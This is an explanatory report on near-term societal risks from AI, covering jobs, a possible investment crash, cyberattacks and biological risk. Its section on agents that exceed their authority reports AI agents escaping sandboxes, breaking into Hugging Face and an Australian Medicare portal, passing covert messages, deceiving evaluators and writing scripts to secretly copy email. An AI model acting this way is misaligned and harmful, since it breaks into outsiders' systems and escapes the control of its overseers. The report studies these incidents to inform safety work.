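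A study of more than 21,000 American firms found that at the companies that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after adoption, as reported in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). This is weak evidence that AI creates junior jobs, because firms that are already growing can afford both to hire more people and to spend more on AI.

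Graduates' job prospects are poor but not collapsing. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 5.6% for recent American graduates in the second quarter of 2026, with 42% underemployed, which usually means having a job that doesn't require a degree. Employers planned in the autumn to cut hiring from the class of 2026 by 2.4%, but by the spring they planned to increase it by 5.6%.

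AI probably explains part of the 19% gap, but nobody yet knows how much. Even if AI explained the whole gap, a gradual fall in hiring within one age group would not be a shock. AI could cause a shock through employment only if firms started dismissing experienced workers in large numbers. Demand for freelancers can change quickly because clients can drop them without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on an online labour platform where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. It also cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

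### If investment in AI collapses

A financial crash could happen without AI replacing anyone, if investors conclude that AI companies will earn too little to justify their share prices and repay their debts. They might conclude this because customers adopt AI slowly, because competition forces prices down, or because an unrelated crisis makes borrowing expensive.

The sums are large enough for such a change of mind to matter. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) reported that some valuations of American share indices were close to those at the peak of the dot-com bubble. By some industry estimates, spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. According to the Bank's December 2025 report, quoted in Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot-com bubble, Bank warns*, large technology companies are likely to raise about half of their share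 from outside, mostly by borrowing.

An AI downturn could hurt the wider economy by reducing investment and household spending. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP. Halving it would directly cut spending by 1% of GDP, although foreign chip suppliers would bear part of the loss. Households would also spend less as their shares lost value. If they lost $10 trillion and spent three cents less for every dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion, or about another 0.9% of GDP. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks this wealth effect has so far supported the economy more than AI investment has.

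Debt could turn a fall in spending into a financial crisis. The dot-com crash ruined many shareholders but caused no American banking crisis. A lender whose borrower defaults may be unable to repay its own creditors. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell other assets to meet a margin call, which lowers the value of those assets for other holders. AI companies also invest in one another and buy one another's products. Because of this circular financing, one company's failure can reduce both the sales and the assets of its partners.

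Central banks see these weaknesses but do not expect a collapse. In July 2026, the Bank of England's committee judged that some vulnerabilities had intensified since December and that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, but that the British financial system had remained resilient (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026). The Bank also called AI companies' debts increasingly complex and opaque, and considered the scale and timing of future productivity gains uncertain (Taaffe-Maguire, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, 2026). The IMF warned that a lasting conflict could slow AI investment significantly, but judged the current effect on financial stability to be modest.

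That judgement could change quickly if borrowing continues to grow. A crash in 2026 would mostly hurt shareholders, but a crash after several more years of debt-financed construction would also hurt lenders. Nobody has a good base rate for this kind of crash, but the danger fits a pattern in which stress builds slowly until a small trigger can cause a crisis.

### If AI succeeds too quickly

The opposite danger received a great deal of attention in February 2026, when the investment research firm CitriniResearch published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". This fictional memo, dated June 2028, describes an America in which AI has exceeded all expectations, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini says explicitly that the memo is a scenario, not a prediction.

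In the story, companies first find that AI coding agents can copy the software they rent, so they demand discounts or cancel their subscriptions. Software firms lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. AI shopping agents then find the cheapest option for every purchase, which ruins businesses that profit when customers don't shop around, such as insurers that rely on automatic renewals.

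In Citrini's scenario, consumer spending falls faster than employment because the workers who lose their jobs are highly paid. Citrini states that the top 10% of American earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, and assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Companies in the scenario respond to weak sales by automating further.

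The crisis then reaches the financial system through private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Many of these loans went to software companies on the assumption that their subscription revenue would last. In the story, a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, goes bad in 2027. The losses fall on life insurers that had invested money from ordinary people's annuities in such loans. By mid-2028, investors are wondering whether the $13 trillion mortgage market is safe, because banks had lent to people who have since lost their high salaries.

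Shares in several companies that Citrini named fell after publication. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith doubts that the fall reflected new information and suggests that traders all got scared together. He also objects that the memo has no explicit model of how the economy works. Another objection, also reported in PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*, is that unemployment above 10% would normally bring tax cuts, public spending or lower interest rates. Another economist, Albrecht, complains in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that Citrini ignores what happens to prices and demand when services become much cheaper.

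Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argues that AI would cause an economic shock only if adoption sped up greatly, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did not respond, there was little new investment and computing power was unlimited. It expects the price of computing to rise with demand until people become the cheaper option for some tasks. It also argues that output cannot surge while spending collapses, because total output equals total spending in the national accounts. This is a fair criticism of what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in those accounts but never circulates, but it doesn't refute the later part of Citrini's story, in which output itself falls.

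A formal model shows how that could happen without near-total replacement of labour. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, assume that workers spend all their wages, while the owners of capital save part of their income. Let J be the share of tasks that firms automate, which in the model is also capital's share of income. Workers then receive and spend (1 − J)Y, where Y is output. If C is the owners' consumption and I is investment, and we ignore the costs of adjusting investment, total spending must satisfy

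Y = (1 − J)Y + C + I, and therefore Y = (C + I)/J.

If J rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while C and I stay the same, output falls by 11%, even though the economy could produce more than before. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the effect on other firms' customers. Weak sales also discourage investment, which makes the slump worse.

Fornaro and Wolf do not consider a slump inevitable, or even the most likely outcome. In their model, the same technology produces a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, because lower interest rates encourage firms to invest. The short-run drawback is inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall, and since employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, prices must rise. Later, interest rates may hit zero, limiting what the central bank can do. Employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour could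 help with both problems.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly AI spreads and whether governments respond. Capital Economics' *AI doom loop* accepts that demand could fall if a few technology firms made huge profits and saved them, but notes that governments could tax and spend those profits. Raghuram Rajan, former head of India's central bank, is less confident. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, he argues that if a few AI companies dominated the market and charged high prices, the outcome could in some ways be worse than Citrini's. With strong competition, cheap AI would lower prices elsewhere and create jobs, and Rajan thinks current trends point that way. If a near-monopoly did emerge, though, governments that cut its profits might also leave it unable to pay its debts, so even successful AI could lead to a financial crisis.

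The early steps of Citrini's story do not match the data well:

| Citrini's story | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Layoffs of office workers begin in early 2026 | No widespread displacement by June, and mainly less hiring of young people (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
| AI-written tools undercut software companies, which cut staff | Job postings for software engineers up 11% in a year in February (Citadel Securities) |
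| Loans to software companies default in 2027 | Signs of more defaults ahead in private credit, but probably contained (IMF) |
| Unemployment reaches 10.2% in 2028 | 4.28% in February (Citadel Securities) |

Citrini's scenario differs most from what has happened so far in who loses out. It depends on highly paid, mid-career people losing their incomes, because they hold the mortgages and do much of the spending. The people who have fallen behind are 22 to 25 years old, and few of them have large mortgages. This does not rule out the scenario for 2028, and economists are unsure. More than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, compared the situation to driving in fog (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*).

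### From economic loss to unrest

Economic loss turns into political disruption when many people suffer it at the same time, blame the same cause and can act on their anger. The best historical evidence that new machinery can provoke violence comes from the Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers burned barns and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing hand threshing, an important source of winter work.

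In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment to identify which parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in about 26% of those parishes, compared with about 14% of the others. Parishes with machines might have been more troubled for other reasons, so they also compared parishes with different soils. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and labourers' grievances could not have affected the soil. This comparison also suggested that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

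The machines had less effect on rioting where labourers could find other work nearby, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor. New technology made riots more likely in places under strain, but it did not determine when the riots would start, since the machines had existed for more than forty years by 1830.

Angry people in modern democracies have other outlets, including elections. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi compared American districts whose industries faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. Strong American demand could also increase imports without harming American producers, so they used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese supply. In presidential elections, more exposed counties shifted towards the Republican candidate. In congressional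 elections, more exposed places with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where white people were a minority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

The same economists also estimated that if import competition had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the three states that decided the 2016 election. Yet related research attributes only 2.0 to 2.4 million lost American jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of employment. The losses had such a large political effect because they were concentrated in particular towns.

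AI's effects may be less concentrated geographically, since offices are spread more widely than furniture or textile factories. But people can see which technology to blame, and unemployed graduates may be better at organising than unemployed farm labourers were. The historian Peter Turchin's forecast of American unrest also centres on frustrated graduates.

People have already organised against AI data centres, for reasons that have little to do with jobs. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents typically object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. This backlash is peaceful and could prevent some disruption by slowing AI down, but it could also hurt lenders who financed a data centre that never opens.

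### Disruption without the gains

Poorer countries could lose jobs to AI while most of the profits go elsewhere. A call centre in Manila earns foreign currency because its workers cost less than Americans. If AI does the same work for less, the Philippines loses export income, and the profits go to an AI company that the Philippine government may be unable to tax. The replies to Citrini that rely on taxing AI companies or cutting interest rates apply mainly to countries that host those companies or can borrow cheaply.

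Korinek and Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that labour-saving technology could reverse much of what developing countries gained from world trade, because abundant labour is their main advantage. In its memo, Citrini imagines this happening to India, which it says exports more than $200 billion of IT services a year. In the story, clients cancel contracts, the rupee loses 18% of its value in four months and India turns to the IMF for help.

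So far this is an argument about exposure, with little evidence of harm. *The Capability Transfer* cites figures showing that youth unemployment has risen in eight of eleven world subregions since 2023, but these figures are too broad to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Many poor countries also have few office jobs to lose, and cheap AI could give people there medical or legal advice they could never afford before. Countries that depend heavily on selling office work to richer ones, such as India and the Philippines, are probably most at risk.

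### Does slow adoption make a shock unlikely?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known case for expecting gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but companies need years to redesign their work, and safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

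Rajan gives a similar example. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. However, an individual exchange could replace its operators overnight, so a change that is slow on average can still be sudden locally.

Adoption figures partly support the thesis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly 50% of American workers were using AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. That contradicts any claim that people take decades to start using a new tool. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying AI and depending on it, and Citadel Securities found that the share of people using AI for work every day was "unexpectedly stable". Employers may be moving faster. *The Capability Transfer* reports that 35% of entry-level job postings in 2026 required AI skills. Wide but shallow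 use would explain why so many people have tried AI while total employment has barely changed.

More capable AI could also speed up its own adoption. A company that installed electric motors had to rebuild its factory, but an AI agent may be able to use the software and documents that employees already use. Liability, regulation and customers' distrust would still take time to overcome.

Slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment, and therefore Citrini's scenario, less likely. But it makes a financial crash more likely, because AI companies and their lenders are investing now in the expectation of large revenues within a few years. If businesses take twenty years to reorganise around AI, the investment may eventually pay off, but many of the loans will come due long before then.

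## Could AI cause sudden accidents or attacks before it is transformative?

AI is already causing sudden incidents, though none so far has come close to a societal catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and in November Google reported a cyberattack that apparently needed no human guidance. A computer break-in can be over before the victim notices it, whereas a financial crash usually builds up over years.

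AI could cause a sudden disaster in several ways. Criminals or governments could use it to attack computers, and someone could use it to make a biological weapon. AI agents could take actions that nobody authorised, or AI could make a mistake in a system that millions of people rely on. In the next few years, a cyberattack on many organisations at once seems the most likely of these. A biological attack could kill far more people, but the evidence that AI makes such an attack easier is weaker.

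### Cyberattacks

When a software company fixes a security flaw, attackers can study the update to find the flaw, then break into computers whose owners have not yet installed the update. Finding the flaw this way takes skill and time, which gives owners a chance to update first. AI shortens that time and lets attackers repeat the process for one update after another.

The hackers in Google's report set up AI agents that compared software before and after each update, found the flaws and exploited them, according to UA.News' *Google says likely first fully automated AI attack*. They targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The agents traded stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence behind, as Otto reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

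Many criminals would accept that trade. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, explains that extortionists need a steady supply of new victims, so they can't quietly exploit a newly found flaw for long. Their best option is to use it quickly against many targets, which means the victims all need outside help in the same week.

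In September, attackers used AI to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*. At one American high school, an attacker gained administrator control of the network within seven minutes of getting in. But the attackers did not gain that level of control at most of the victims, and a firewall blocked them elsewhere. Ordinary defences that are already in place still work against fast attackers.

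AI also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an attack. In May, Google's researchers concluded that AI had probably written a criminal group's attack code, because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Clues like these don't identify the person who used the AI. Google describes the November hackers as Russian-speaking because their documentation was in Russian, which doesn't show who they were or whether a government employed them.

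Such attacks will probably recur because each one requires few resources. Even before these two campaigns, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but they must then persuade thousands of schools and small firms to install the fixes.

### Biological attacks

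A chatbot could help a would-be attacker plan laboratory work or find out why an experiment failed. The attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice, so preparation would be slow, but the resulting outbreak might spread quickly. If infections doubled every three days, ten cases would become about 10,000 in a month.

The first patients would fall ill days after the pathogen's release, possibly in several countries, and doctors might not be able to tell an attack from a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. An unidentified attacker could also try again.

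The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The whole process was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

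The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completing the process. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit more from advice. But a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining a dangerous pathogen and spreading it. The main limitation is the age of the models. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into capable virologists, but much stronger models have come out since, and researchers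 do not appear to have published a comparable trial of them.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep their actions from affecting the outside world. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents could not finish a task by permitted means and found a way that was not permitted.

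In July, the agents were taking a very difficult cybersecurity test when they escaped their sandbox and searched for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About a month earlier, an agent researching medical spending had hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after the portal blocked its access to some information. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Australian government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

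| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) |
| Who noticed it first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about other activity by the agents prompted OpenAI to investigate its own systems. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found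 one of OpenAI's server addresses in its own investigation.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its agents began leaving one another messages on a shared internal server in May, and one of its teams noticed some of this activity later that month. An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents, but the people on call advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders of the response still didn't understand what the messages meant. A day later, the agents had regained internet access by a new route.

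OpenAI reacted much more strongly once it learned of the Hugging Face incident. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that was mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions again, the company announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

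The response to the Medicare break-in was far slower. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the access, in a review of past activity, and at least four more to report it, so Australia waited about 12 weeks from 18 June. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI may not have been able to discover the access sooner, since the review covered billions of runs, but the later delays were avoidable.

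Other developers have disclosed similar incidents:

- Anthropic reported four between July and September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. One model deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, as SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* recounts.
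- A Meta model broke into another company after a testing firm gave it internet access by mistake, and changed that company's internal systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists Google among the developers with similar cases.
- In October, about 40 agents that a research company was testing probed the website of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI. Epoch AI noticed them itself and gave them a channel for contacting its staff, which received 487 messages in three hours, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The research company identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

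Victims often learn of such access only because a developer tells them. In October, India's computer emergency team reported that developers' agents had read business records, some of them personal, at several Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed. Australian systems also failed to detect the Medicare access. Hugging Face and Epoch AI did notice, but they are technology organisations with unusual expertise. A hospital or a town council would probably depend on the developer to tell it. OpenAI alone has had to notify more than 100 organisations.

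Further incidents are likely because there are so many agent runs. If only one run in ten million led to unauthorised access, a billion runs would produce about 100 cases. Developers can lower the rate, but they are also running more agents, and the agents are more capable. The METR and Redwood Research investigators who spent six days at OpenAI concluded that better security alone would not prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

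Official testing supports their concern. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions, some of which involved deceiving people, during evaluations of their cyber capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This shows that leading models will sometimes exceed their instructions when they can, but a count from a test doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

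### Mistakes in essential systems

AI can also cause damage through ordinary mistakes. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that faulty changes by Amazon's AI coding tool caused at least two outages in 2025 at its cloud business, which rents computing power to many other companies. At Meta, an employee followed incorrect advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view.

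Such failures spread fast because many organisations depend on the same few providers. They are also likely to recur, since AI lets programmers make more changes than their colleagues can carefully check. Responsibility is hard to assign even when everyone knows what happened. For example, Meta pointed out that its agent had only answered a question, and blamed the employee who acted on the answer.

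A series of American outages in November showed how quickly people now suspect AI. A communications failure on 13 November stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos* reports 1.5 million affected passengers and more than 18,000 delayed or cancelled flights over three days. Microsoft, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems around the same time. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then passed on an unnamed expert's theory that "super intelligence" was overwhelming older systems, without offering technical evidence.

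The causes appear to have been mundane and unrelated. The contractor responsible for the aviation network blamed two incompatible types of router. JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and Microsoft had run short of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The aviation regulator switched off its new routers the day after Mullin's interview and went back to 25-year-old equipment, according to Lichtenberg's *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (2026). It could do this without settling whether AI was involved.

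AI apparently played no part in these outages, but they disrupted more people's lives than all the known break-ins by AI agents combined. They give some idea of how much disruption an AI error in a critical system could cause.

### Why the harm has stayed small

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and limited private data. At Medicare, they obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that they had read patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

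Ordinary hackers have done much worse than the AI agent described in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The article lists earlier Australian breaches, including one in 2024 that exposed the personal and health information of 12.9 million people and drove MediSecure, the company that held the data, into administration. Hospitals and pharmacies kept working, so even that breach was not a societal catastrophe.

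The agents did little damage partly because it wouldn't have helped them get the test answers or statistics they were trying to get. An extortionist with the same access to Hugging Face might have encrypted its files or tampered with software that other companies download. The targets also mattered, because people can manage for a week without a library of datasets or a statistics website, but not without electricity or payments.

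Containment also limited the harm. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and the Medicare portal was separate from the system that holds patients' records. Containment is the only one of these factors that defenders control, and it depends on someone noticing the intrusion.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Security experts have questioned this, because the internet consists of many separate systems and such a takeover would require enormous resources. But agents could do serious harm without taking over the internet, by disabling a few companies that banks, airlines and hospitals all rely on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says agents could get out of control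 in financial markets just as they have on computer networks. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access.

### Warnings or background noise?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and many safety researchers agree. On this view, small incidents are useful because they reveal a danger while it is still easy to fix. After July, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, spent more on monitoring and delayed valuable training. It might have done little of this if the agents had only damaged its own servers. One of the independent investigators argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and may be the last we get.

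The opposite worry is that people get used to such incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported cases a day of AI systems getting out of control in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the rise may reflect publicity about Hugging Face, and most of the cases were presumably trivial. But at more than 300 a month, few will get much attention, and a serious case could easily be mistaken for a trivial one.

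OpenAI's conduct before July supports this worry. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had already seen the agents misusing the server, and apparently treated the misuse as a technical nuisance.

So far, incidents seem to change behaviour when they harm an outsider and become public. About a dozen American states are now suing OpenAI over its safety measures, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, and California's complaint cites Hugging Face. Incidents that stay inside a company lead to narrower fixes. OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. The company suspects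 the cause was training meant to protect its models from malicious instructions.

A warning is of limited use if nobody knows what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. Investigators could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Without such an investigation, a developer may only block the route its agents used last time, as OpenAI did in early July.

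## What do forecasters expect?

Most forecasters expect AI to cause at least one deadly or very expensive event by 2050, but few expect it to transform the economy by 2030. Experts' answers to one large survey imply a chance of such an event of about one in six by 2031 and one in three by 2035. Economists think the American economy will stay fairly close to its trend unless AI progress is exceptionally fast, which they consider unlikely.

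Neither forecast shows how much social disruption to expect. An accident that killed 50 people would cause little disruption in a large country, and a severe recession can do great harm without changing an economy's long-run growth.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its panel monthly until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged when they took part in earlier research, so the institute weights the group's answers to match the national population.

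Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey give probabilities or quantities and explain their reasoning. The institute sometimes repeats a question to see whether opinions have changed. It first did this in the eighth wave, when it asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040.

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions come with a rule for deciding the answer later, so that it can score the forecasts. These rules can be narrow. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.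 The 50% figure therefore understates the chance that a government will step in on safety grounds.

Some outcomes have no official statistic, so the institute relies on the panel's later judgement. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute originally reported as a 23% chance that it would happen.

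The pseudonymous critic titotal, following up another reader's objection, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be almost certain that she will win. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Other respondents may have misread the question and given their own probability, so nobody can work out what the average expert believed.

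The institute accepted the point and changed its wording. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The mistake affected only one of the report's 18 questions, though it was the one people most wanted to quote.

### Behind the median

The median, the middle answer when all the forecasts are in order, can hide disagreement within a panel. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave at least 81%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

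The high forecasts don't seem to come from people with AI products to sell. When the institute compared the four professions with one another on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

A median also leaves out what forecasters think an event would mean. In February 2026, the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish" on this basis. Many of them thought an early win would prove little, because the test has many questions about weather, sport and financial data, where AI has better access to information. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'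 services, so it has an interest in this reading, but it quotes their explanations accurately enough to show that a date alone can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* has since reported that specialised AI systems equal or beat top humans on such tests, so the forecast dates may have been too late.

### A deadly or very expensive event

LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is its most direct attempt to forecast harm from AI. The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public's figure was 35%, perhaps partly because the public expects slower AI progress on most of LEAP's questions.

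The institute then asked when the event would happen, assuming that it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall probability gives rough estimates for the nearer dates:

| Chance of at least one such event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 16% | 18% |
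| By 2035 | 31% | 35% |
| By 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The first two rows are approximations, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, three experts might put the overall chance at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance of an early date at 60%, 25% and 10%. Multiplying the medians, 62% and 25%, gives about 16%. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives 12%, 16% and 9% for 2031, with a median of 12%. The error disappears if the experts who think the event more likely also expect it sooner, although the average of their answers would then be well above the median.

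The experts' answers imply a fairly steady risk of about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% a year for the following four years, and 4% a year after that. This is surprising if AI will become far more capable and widely used. Perhaps the experts expect defences to improve at a similar speed, or they may have chosen round numbers without considering the yearly risk they implied.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. This roughly matches the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents repeatedly broke into computers and the largest disruption came from faults in ordinary infrastructure. However, the forecasts predate the July attack on Hugging Face.

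The threshold for deaths is much lower than the financial one. If we value a life at $10 million, which is close to what American regulators use, 50 deaths correspond to $500 million, or 1/200 of the financial threshold. A single crash of an AI-controlled passenger plane could qualify, which would be terrible but too small to count as a shock. The 62% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the chance of an AI-caused shock than to an estimate of it, although it might leave out an economic crisis spread over many months, which might not count as an "event".

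### Slow and rapid progress

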